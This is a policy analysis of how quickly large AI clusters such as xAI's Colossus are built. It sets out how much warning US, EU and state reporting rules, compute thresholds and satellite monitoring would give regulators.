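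Amazon's New Carlisle site reached a gigawatt in March 2026 and xAI's Colossus 2 followed in June. Cleanview concludes that grid power, not jet engines, delivered the first gigawatt data center. But Amazon had started a year before xAI, which generated power on site with turbines and took about ten months less. On-site generation can evidently save a lot of time at this scale, though whether it does depends on the builder and on regulators. In March 2026, for example, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for another of OpenAI's planned sites.

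### How unusual is Colossus?

Colossus's build time for its first 100,000 chips is still an outlier. Neither Amazon nor Crusoe came close to it, even though their first phases started operating a year later, when xAI's speed was well known. The next fastest site in the table is xAI's second, which took about twice as long and has almost three times the compute.

xAI's 122-day build time clearly doesn't carry over to a gigawatt site, but much of its speed advantage does. Colossus 2 took four times as long to reach a gigawatt as Colossus 1 took to reach its original 100,000 chips, yet it was still by far the fastest of the three gigawatt sites. This suggests that xAI has a repeatable method, which relies on existing buildings, rented turbines and a willingness to apply for permits late.

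SpaceX's planned expansion will soon be a harder test of the method. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company has 3.6 gigawatts under construction and now aims for about 13 gigawatts in 2027. They think this is possible and say they have identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity for it. Some delay seems likely, given how long Colossus 2 took to get from its first cluster to a gigawatt, but even half the target would be several times what SpaceX had running in autumn 2026.

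### The first phase comes long before the finished campus

Builders of very large sites start using the first building before the last is finished. The first building at Abilene held about 127,000 H100-equivalents, more than the original Colossus, and was operating 13 months before the campus was complete. At 30% of peak speed, it could have done all the computation used to train Grok 4 in about five months. That run would have ended around the end of February 2026, when six of the eight buildings had yet to start operating.

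The other sites follow the same pattern. New Carlisle had 300,000 H100-equivalents running nine months before it passed a gigawatt, and Colossus 2 had 278,000 about eight months before it did. An authority that plans around the completion date or the gigawatt mark would leave the developer time to train a frontier model first.

The size of the finished campus is also a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, even if no network connects them, so a data center in its database may contain several clusters. Several companies may also share a data center, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2.

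The useful figure for oversight is the time from the start of work to the first usable phase. This was about 16 months at both New Carlisle and Abilene, which were built on empty land, and between four and eight months at xAI's converted buildings. The first outward sign of work at Colossus 1 was a new road beside an old factory.

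## How much notice do rules on reporting clusters assume?

The United States has tried once to make the owners of AI clusters report them to the federal government. President Biden imposed this requirement in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the rule that would have put reporting on a regular schedule. xAI planned and built Colossus between those dates. The draft rule's filing schedule was too slow to keep up with a builder like xAI, but the rule would have largely made up for this by requiring companies to report what they planned to build in the next six months.

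### What the order required

The duty required any organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The interim definition in the Federal Register (2023) covered clusters whose machines were in a single data center, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. A separate duty covered developers of models above a training threshold.

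The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government keep American industry ready to supply national defense. It lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of the country's industrial base. Commerce reasoned that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software increasingly rely on AI, so the government needed to know who could build the most capable models and how reliable they were. These powers to gather information are broad, but neither the order nor the draft rule let Commerce delay a cluster or refuse permission for one. The Act also keeps the information confidential unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defense, so the public would probably have learned nothing.

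The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On day 88, 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that major developers and providers of computing power had sent their first answers by September. The survey probably came too early to cover Colossus, since talks between xAI and Memphis officials began only in March. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI reported the cluster later.

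The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the draft rule on 9 September, a week after Musk had declared Colossus complete. By then 315 days had passed since the order, long enough to build Colossus two and a half times. The public could comment until 11 October. When the order was revoked in January 2025, xAI was within weeks of doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips.

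A slow start like this doesn't necessarily make a rule useless, because a government writes the rule once and can then apply it to every later cluster. It matters more in the long run whether the rule's schedule would have worked.

### Did 100,000 H100s count as a large cluster?

The draft in the Federal Register (2024) kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but changed the other conditions. The network now had to be faster than 300 gigabits per second. The machines no longer had to be in a single data center, so neighbouring buildings could count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. Machines could also count as connected if they were linked only through other machines.

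Whether Colossus met the threshold depends on the number format used to measure its speed, because chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training at the time, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

- At 16 bits, 100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ = 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is 1% below the threshold.
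- At 8 bits, the same chips reach about 2 × 10²⁰, or twice the threshold.

An owner would have had to report a cluster at about 101,000 H100s on the first reading and about 50,500 on the second. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the 2023 order didn't specify a number format. The draft rule didn't either, but it did exclude sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the speed that Nvidia advertises. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the industry's convention.

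The 8-bit reading seems more natural, because the draft refers to a theoretical maximum and also counts operations on whole numbers. A company could still have argued that the maximum was "for AI training" and that it trained in 16 bits. That argument would soon have stopped working for xAI, since 200,000 H100s exceed the threshold in either format and Musk announced that expansion in September 2024. But the rule still needs a clearer definition, because on a plausible reading the world's best-known new cluster falls 1% below the threshold.

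The draft had a similar gap in the questions it required. Once a company had notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency behind the rule, BIS would send it questions. These had to cover four topics, which concerned models, their security and their testing. The topics did not include a cluster's location and total computing power, which the order had named. BIS could, and presumably would, have added questions about them.

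### How quarterly filing compares with 122 days

Companies would have filed on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each filing would have covered the quarter just ended and anything planned for the following six months.

Suppose first that owners had to report only past events. The delay would be longest for an event on the first day of a quarter. A company that acquired a cluster on 1 July would have until 15 October, 106 days later, to report it. If the start of work also counted as an event, a company that began on 1 July and built as fast as xAI could wait until day 106 to report and finish on day 122, giving Commerce 16 days' notice.

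Commerce would know even less than that suggests, because the quarterly filing was only an email identifying the activity. Companies then had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. Even if BIS sent its questions the day it received the email, full answers could arrive as late as day 136, two weeks after the builder had finished.

The duty to report plans helps a great deal. xAI was already talking to Memphis officials in March 2024. If it had decided to build Colossus by 15 April, it would have had to report the cluster that day, 18 days before work started and 140 days before Musk's announcement. The table applies three versions of the duty to Colossus, as if the draft rule had already been in force, and to a cluster that takes 122 days to build, with the worst possible timing.

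| What owners must report | First filing on Colossus | Worst case for a 122-day build |
|---|---|---|
| Finished clusters | 15 October 2024, 43 days after completion | 106 days after completion |
| Finished clusters and work under way | 15 July 2024, 49 days before completion | 16 days before completion |
| The same, plus plans for the next six months | 15 April 2024, 140 days before completion | 31 days before completion |

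The worst case in the last row is a company that decides to build the day after a filing date and starts work at once. That seems unlikely for a project of this size, because someone has to find a building, power and chips first. If a company plans more than six months ahead, the draft rule would have given Commerce three to six months' notice.

These figures depend on when an idea becomes a plan, which the draft doesn't define. Companies look at many sites and build on few, so a firm that wanted to put off reporting a project could call it undecided until it had signed a lease. Commerce would have had trouble disproving this without the firm's internal documents, though the Defense Production Act allows it to inspect records.

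Unlike a single notice, quarterly filing keeps the information up to date. After its first filing, a company would have had to file every quarter while it had something to report, then confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new. At Southaven, where regulators had an outdated count of xAI's turbines, quarterly filing might have revealed the growth sooner.

### What the later bills would tell an authority

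In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators reused the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. Sponsors of the 2026 disclosure bills are mainly concerned instead about electricity prices, water and pollution, and any size thresholds in those bills are usually in megawatts.

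Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced one of these in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), a 2024 version made reporting voluntary, while the new one would require every AI data center above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. Colossus's first stage had 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, and at that ratio 50 megawatts is enough for about 33,000. The bill would therefore cover much smaller clusters than the executive order did.

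It would add little warning time, however. The Senate companion bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), applies to entities that operate a data center, so it wouldn't require reports on sites still under construction. The EPA could fine an operator only once a report was six months late. Reports also wouldn't have to include the number of chips, the models being trained or the names of the companies using the site.

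Operators would have to report their electrical capacity and their "performance per watt", and multiplying the two gives an estimate of a site's total speed. A cluster like the first stage of Colossus would report 150 million watts and about 6.6 × 10¹¹ operations per second per watt, which comes to about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Whether this works depends on how the EPA defines performance, and operators could ask the agency to withhold the figure as confidential business information.

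Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, from October 2026, would also cover proposed data centers. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, would collect and publish information on them and on existing sites. Operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and whether the owners have signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. That last disclosure would have been useful in Memphis, where utility officials had signed such agreements. Companies that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day.

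Senator Mark Warner's bill sets a clearer deadline. New data centers of 25 megawatts or more would have to submit estimates of their electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before starting operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) exempts dedicated federal data centers, so an authority would not learn of the government's own clusters this way.

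The *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill sponsored by Representative LaMonica McIver, would require the earliest notice. A developer would have to publish an AI data center's location, resource needs and likely environmental impact 180 days before taking any "definitive step" to establish it. Such steps include site work, a binding power contract and firm orders for large generators or chillers. A developer that built as fast as xAI, which took 122 days, would therefore give at least 302 days' notice before completion.

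McIver's bill explicitly covers retrofitted and leased buildings, so fitting out an old factory would count. Buying the factory might not, because the clause on land applies only to property zoned or designated for an AI data center. The list doesn't mention chip orders, but its general wording about significant financial commitments could cover them.

These bills would give an authority worried about AI training a decent map of large sites, with their locations, owners and power use. Most of this information would be public, unlike the answers to Commerce's survey, so researchers and neighbours could check it. It would not show who rents the computers or whether the renters are training a model. None of the bills would require notice when a training run begins.

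None of this is likely to become law soon. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. However, Democrats take over the House in January, and Barragán sits on the committee that would consider hers. For now, federal arrangements for frontier models start much later in the process. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

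### When should the duty to report begin?

These proposals start the clock at different moments. The table shows what several possible triggers would have meant for the first stage of Colossus.

| Trigger | When an authority would have heard | Burden on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of chips or power equipment | Before or during the build, depending on the order | Reveals suppliers and strategy; plans may change |
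| 180 days before operation | By January or February 2024, before the known talks with Memphis | May force the firm to wait |
| Start of work on the site | Early May 2024 | One notice about a fact the firm already knows |
| First power to the chips | July or August 2024 | Very small |
| End of the year | 2025 | A routine form based on meter readings |

A reporting duty triggered by chip purchases can give the most notice, but is also the easiest to get wrong. Some of xAI's chips came from Tesla's order with Nvidia, so a duty tied to xAI's own orders would have missed them unless it also covered orders transferred between companies. Buyers with many sites may not know where a chip will go when they order it. Publishing orders would also help competitors, which is a good reason to keep the reports confidential.

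The start of work is easier to verify. It still needs a definition, because SpaceX and Epoch AI give start dates for Colossus 2 that are nearly five months apart. McIver's bill deals with this fairly well by naming grading, excavation and the installation of industrial cooling.

Reporting at power-on or at the end of the year is easy and accurate, but it gives no warning, and annual reports can arrive very late. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, Warner's bill requires annual reports by 31 December covering the prior year. If that means the previous calendar year, the annual figures for a cluster that started in July 2024 could arrive as late as December 2025, ten months after xAI released Grok 3. The Congressional Record (2026) contains a somewhat better design, in which operators of sites above 25 megawatts would also project their energy use for at least the next five years.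 These projections could reveal a planned expansion, but not a new site.

The 180-day notice period in Warner's bill also works as a minimum lead time. If xAI had filed its estimates as soon as the Memphis talks began in March 2024, it could not have turned on its first chips until late August or September, a delay of between a few weeks and three months. Most builders would face no delay, because sites like Abilene take well over a year to build and their owners could file during construction. The notice period would therefore delay the fastest builders most, and they are also the ones an authority would otherwise hear about too late.

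The fines may be too small to make those builders wait. If hardware worth $10 billion, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for the second phase of Colossus, loses its value evenly over four years, each idle day costs almost $7 million. Warner's bill would fine a company at most $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report, and even Vindman's maximum of $1 million is far below the cost of waiting.

Paperwork is a minor burden by comparison. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its draft rule's thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying. If all 15 had to file, each would spend an average of about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. McIver's bill would burden far more firms, and more heavily, because it has no size threshold and requires an independent environmental analysis even for part of a building.

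The best rule would probably combine the executive order's cluster threshold, with the number format specified, and a notice due within two weeks of the first firm order for power equipment or the start of site work, whichever comes first. Even with site work as the only trigger, Commerce would have heard about Colossus by 17 May 2024, 108 days before completion. The draft rule's quarterly updates could then have covered later growth. An authority would still need a way to check the filings. In March 2025 a photographer recorded 35 turbines at Colossus, where xAI had applied for a permit for 15.

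## How soon can a new cluster cross a training threshold?

If all its chips had worked on one model, the first stage of Colossus could have passed the European Union's training threshold in about three days and the higher American one in about a month. Laws with such thresholds are in force in the EU and California, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, has the same threshold as the two states. The EU expects developers to give notice while they are still planning a run, but the American rules mostly apply only once a model is released.

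### The arithmetic

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. To find how soon a cluster reaches a threshold, put the threshold in place of C and solve for the time:

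L = C ÷ (N × H × U)

For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, H is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. U is well below 100%, partly because chips have to wait for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and Epoch AI has used 30%. At 40%, the original Colossus performs 100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that rate, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 253,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

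| Total computation | 100,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (lowest proposed international ceiling) | 7 hours | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 2.9 days | 1.5 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York, FRONTIER Act) | 29 days | 15 days | 2.9 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 146 days | 73 days | 15 days |

The columns roughly match Colossus in September 2024, Colossus in February 2025 and Colossus 2 in June 2026.

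The 40% figure is a guess, but the conclusions don't depend much on it. 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days at 50% of peak, 39 days at 30%, and 59 days at a poor 20%. The number format could matter as much, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained entirely in the faster 8-bit format, at the same share of peak, would cross each threshold in half the time.

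The table also assumes that the whole cluster is used to train one model. Operators usually keep some chips for experiments or for answering users' questions, and a run that gets half the chips takes twice as long.

Much smaller clusters can cross the same thresholds if they run for longer. At 40% of peak performance, about 21,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, and about 800 reach it in a year. A developer needs about 8,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, less than a tenth of the number in the original Colossus.

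### When did Grok 3 cross the thresholds?

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first major model trained on Colossus. If all 100,000 chips started training the model on 2 September 2024, the day Musk announced that the cluster was online, the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP on 5 September and 10²⁶ on 1 October, at least four months before the release.

The first crossing may have come even earlier. Epoch AI dates the first operation of Colossus to 11 August, with 35 megawatts of power for the computers. At the full cluster's ratio of 150 megawatts to 100,000 chips, that is enough to run about 23,000 chips. They would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP by about 24 August, nine days before Musk's announcement.

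The dates also give a rough idea of how large the run could have been. From 2 September to the end of January, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would have performed about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 probably used somewhat less, since the chips are unlikely to have been used only for this run for five months, and even the later Grok 4 took only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. However, xAI was also adding chips that winter, which could have raised the total. Even a fifth of the estimate would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

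So Grok 3 was very likely above every threshold in these laws for most of its training. An authority that learned of the run when it crossed 10²⁶ FLOP would still have had months before the release.

### The EU's two-week deadline

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider (the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name) then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

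Early notice is possible because the duty to notify applies once a developer learns that a model will cross the threshold. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks from then to send the notice.

However, the Act sets no minimum time between the estimate and the start of training. A developer that makes its estimate a month ahead has to notify the Commission at least 16 days before the run begins. A developer that makes it on the morning of the run can wait until day 14, by which time 100,000 H100s would have performed 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times the threshold. Nobody reserves 100,000 chips without some idea of what they will train, so the second developer would have trouble explaining why it hadn't known earlier that the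 run would cross the threshold. But the Commission would need the company's internal documents to prove that it had known.

The European Commission accepts estimates that, in the provider's best judgement, are within 30% of the true figure. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, send no notice and end up at 1.04 × 10²⁵. It has to track its computing during the run and notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The original Colossus would take about 17 hours to get from the first total to the second.

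The notice can be short. Its main items are the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. The cluster's location isn't among the items, so the Commission would learn that a large run was coming but not where.

If the duty had been in force in 2024, it could have worked well for Grok 3. xAI presumably knew by 5 June, when the Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project, that its next model would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Its notice would then have been due by 19 June, 75 days before Musk declared the cluster complete and about eight months before the release. But the duty began only on 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

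The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers could keep a model trained in Memphis out of Europe, but they probably couldn't stop the training. The European release is therefore usually the event that matters to the Commission, and even a notice on day 14 of a five-month project leaves more than four months to prepare for it.

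It is less certain whether the Commission can use those months. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to examine a few new models closely, but not dozens.

A developer could try to avoid the duty by keeping its model in-house. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts among these any model used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. A company that used a model purely for research would have a better argument, since the Act's definition excludes models in research and development before they reach the market.

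### California and New York wait for the release

The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, traces the American thresholds to Executive Order 14110, which also contained the cluster threshold. The state laws use the order's number but don't require early reports, as the order did.

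Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, S.B. 53, in September 2025. Developers of frontier models, meaning those above the threshold, must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it. The report covers topics such as the model's intended uses and the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a general framework for managing those risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

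New York's RAISE Act is now very similar. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. The law firm Davis Polk lists the main duties from January 2027 as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A model trained in Memphis would therefore be covered once New Yorkers could use it, if not before.

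Neither state requires a notice when a developer plans a run, starts it or crosses 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's disclosures from large developers cover ownership and business information, so they could reveal that a company exists but not what it is training. A developer may publish its model report on the day of release, in which case the report gives no advance warning.

An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. These companies could have been a second source of information about large runs, independent of the developer. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and the newer law applies only to developers.

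### The FRONTIER Act could stop a run it had no notice of

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. (The text dated 22 July prints this as 10 × 26, which would cover any model that took more than 260 operations to train.)

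The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Otherwise, a developer could stop the main run just below the threshold and continue training under another name. A model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs another 5 × 10²⁴ to cross the threshold, which would take 100,000 H100s about a day and a half.

It is unclear whether the bill counts a model as a frontier model before its training crosses the threshold. The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, which suggests that duties begin on the first day of a run. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which may exclude a model that has not yet reached that total. This may not matter much for early warning, because the main report on a model is due only before or at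 deployment, as in California.

Registration could come sooner. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would have to file a statement within 90 days of first qualifying, although no statement would be due until a year after the law's enactment. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold. The statement would list the company's owners, offices and contacts, but not its clusters or training runs.

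Suppose a new developer starts a run on 100,000 H100s on day 0 and releases the model on day 150. The run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3 and 10²⁶ FLOP on day 29. The table shows the last day on which the developer could lawfully give notice under each rule.

| Rule | Latest notice | Compared with crossing that rule's threshold | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, with an estimate made 30 days before the run | 16 days before the run | 19 days before | 166 days |
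| EU, with an estimate made on day 0 | Day 14 | 11 days after | 136 days |
| California and New York | Day 150 | 121 days after | None |
| FRONTIER Act, report on the model | Day 150 | 121 days after | None |
| FRONTIER Act, registration, if the company becomes large on day 0 | Day 90 | 61 days after | 60 days, with no details of the model |

This is a strange result for the FRONTIER Act, because the bill grants much stronger powers than the state laws do. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. To use that power during training, the Secretary would have to know about the run, which the reporting duties don't guarantee.

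Some of the bill's other provisions might help. Every three months, large developers would submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to give licensed outside assessors access to their records and staff. The assessors would report to the government at least every six months and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it. A newcomer with a huge cluster and little revenue would have neither duty. A simple notice at the start of training from anyone who expects to cross 10²⁶ FLOP would fix most of this problem with very little burden.

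The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Is compute still a good proxy for capability?

The EU's threshold reflects the AI models of 2023 and now covers many that are no longer exceptional. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, though LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among its priorities for the year. If 36 more models crossed the threshold, the evaluation unit would have one staff member for each.

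Raising the threshold would shorten the list, but more capable models would also fall below it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, far below the American threshold. The original Colossus could train it in just over three days instead of 29.

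A regulator that wants to follow both trends may need to raise or lower its threshold. The Commission can adjust its threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the Act's threshold.

The counting rules leave other gaps. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the European Commission doesn't require the small model's total to include the compute that went into the larger one. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold while having much of the larger model's ability. The Commission's guidance also says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider only if its changes take more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, another company could use almost 10²⁶ on changes, or almost ten times the EU's threshold, without taking on the provider's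 duties.

Compute used after release is even harder to include. A model can often do better if it works longer on each question, but none of these thresholds includes the computation that takes place when people use the model. As developers rely more on such methods, training compute becomes a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but still considers a threshold the most suitable approach for now, partly because providers can estimate training compute fairly easily. The EU's system leaves some room for using the threshold only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Providers can use forecasts of a model's test results to argue that it isn't among the most advanced even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission can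 designate models below the threshold.

For early warning, defenders of compute thresholds have a much stronger argument, because the alternatives come too late. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and revenue is easy to check but describes the past. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York dropped compute from its definition of a large developer in favor of revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. That is a reasonable way to decide who can afford heavy paperwork, but it would miss a company that raised billions, built a cluster in four months and trained its first frontier model before selling anything.

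The critics are more convincing about what should happen once a model crosses the threshold. In the EU, a single compute threshold triggers both the notice and a set of demanding duties, and those duties continue while the Commission considers a provider's objections. It would make more sense to keep a low threshold for a short notice and use tests of the model itself to decide on the heavier duties. The notice would then remain useful even as the threshold became outdated, because a developer whose model was flagged unnecessarily would have to do little more than fill in a form.

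### Fast building changes who is above the line

When clusters are built quickly, any list of frontier developers soon goes out of date. A builder as fast as xAI can have 100,000 chips running 122 days after starting work and a model past 10²⁶ FLOP 29 days later, for a total of 151 days. The total could be shorter if training begins on the first chips to arrive. An authority that surveyed the industry once a year could easily miss the whole process.

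One new site can also let several developers cross the threshold. If the three companies at Colossus 2 split its 1.1 million H100-equivalents equally, each could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in eight days. Authorities may know who owns the building but not how many companies can cross the threshold there.

If developers use larger clusters to train larger models and training still takes several months, each run will cross a fixed threshold earlier, which helps oversight. In a 100-day run, 100,000 H100s pass 10²⁶ FLOP on day 29, while a million pass it on day 3. With the larger cluster, a duty to report when a run crosses the threshold would give almost as much warning before release as a duty to report when it starts. But the report would still come only after the crossing, so an authority that wanted to prevent a run would need notice at the planning stage.

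Legislators have assumed a slower pace. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. That minimum wait is 29 days longer than a builder as fast as xAI would need to go from an empty factory to a model above the current threshold.

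## Can outsiders see a cluster being built?

Outsiders who know where a large AI data center is being built can follow the work well from satellite images. They can estimate the data center's power within a useful range and its computing speed more roughly. Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. A builder that converts an old factory, as xAI did in Memphis, also skips most of the stages an analyst would watch for.

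### How an analyst reads a building site

Most of this work uses ordinary daylight satellite photographs. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to see cleared land and new buildings. Recognising equipment requires about 50 centimetres per pixel or less. According to FAS, recent images of that quality cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

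On empty land, the first sign is a patch of bare soil, often with fenced yards and storage units. Foundations come next, and photographs of them can show where the rows of racks will stand. Crews then put up the steel frame and add walls and a roof, which is usually flat and pale. The finished shell could still be a warehouse, and probably is if it is surrounded only by trucks and loading bays.

Observers can identify a data center by its outdoor equipment. Epoch AI looks for cooling units (rectangular boxes with fans on top), backup generators (rows of boxes along the building) and a substation, which in the United States is usually a grey slab with transformers and cables. AI sites need a lot of outdoor cooling because one rack of AI servers can use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

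Images show only what exists, so analysts turn to permits for the builder's plans. Air permits usually list the backup generators and their capacity, and applications may include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. But some local governments don't put permits online, and builders change their plans. Epoch AI therefore compares sources where it can. For each building at Abilene, it had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

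### From fans to chips

To turn a picture of cooling units into an estimate of power, Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that visible features, such as the number and diameter of a unit's fans, predict fairly well how much heat the unit can remove. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain explains that the team relies on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. Two formulas lead from the cooling units to the chips:

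IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead covers heat from power supplies and lighting. The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment.

Colossus 2 offers a check on the method. On 8 September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 megawatts. If all of that was IT power, dividing it by 1.14 leaves about 175 megawatts for AI servers. By SpaceX's later figures, the servers at the site use about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, so 175 megawatts would run about 92,000 chips. Each chip is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, which makes 230,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX told investors that the first cluster had about 110,000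 chips, so the estimate is 16% too low. That is quite good for an estimate based on counting chillers in a photograph, and xAI may have added more chillers before the cluster started up in October.

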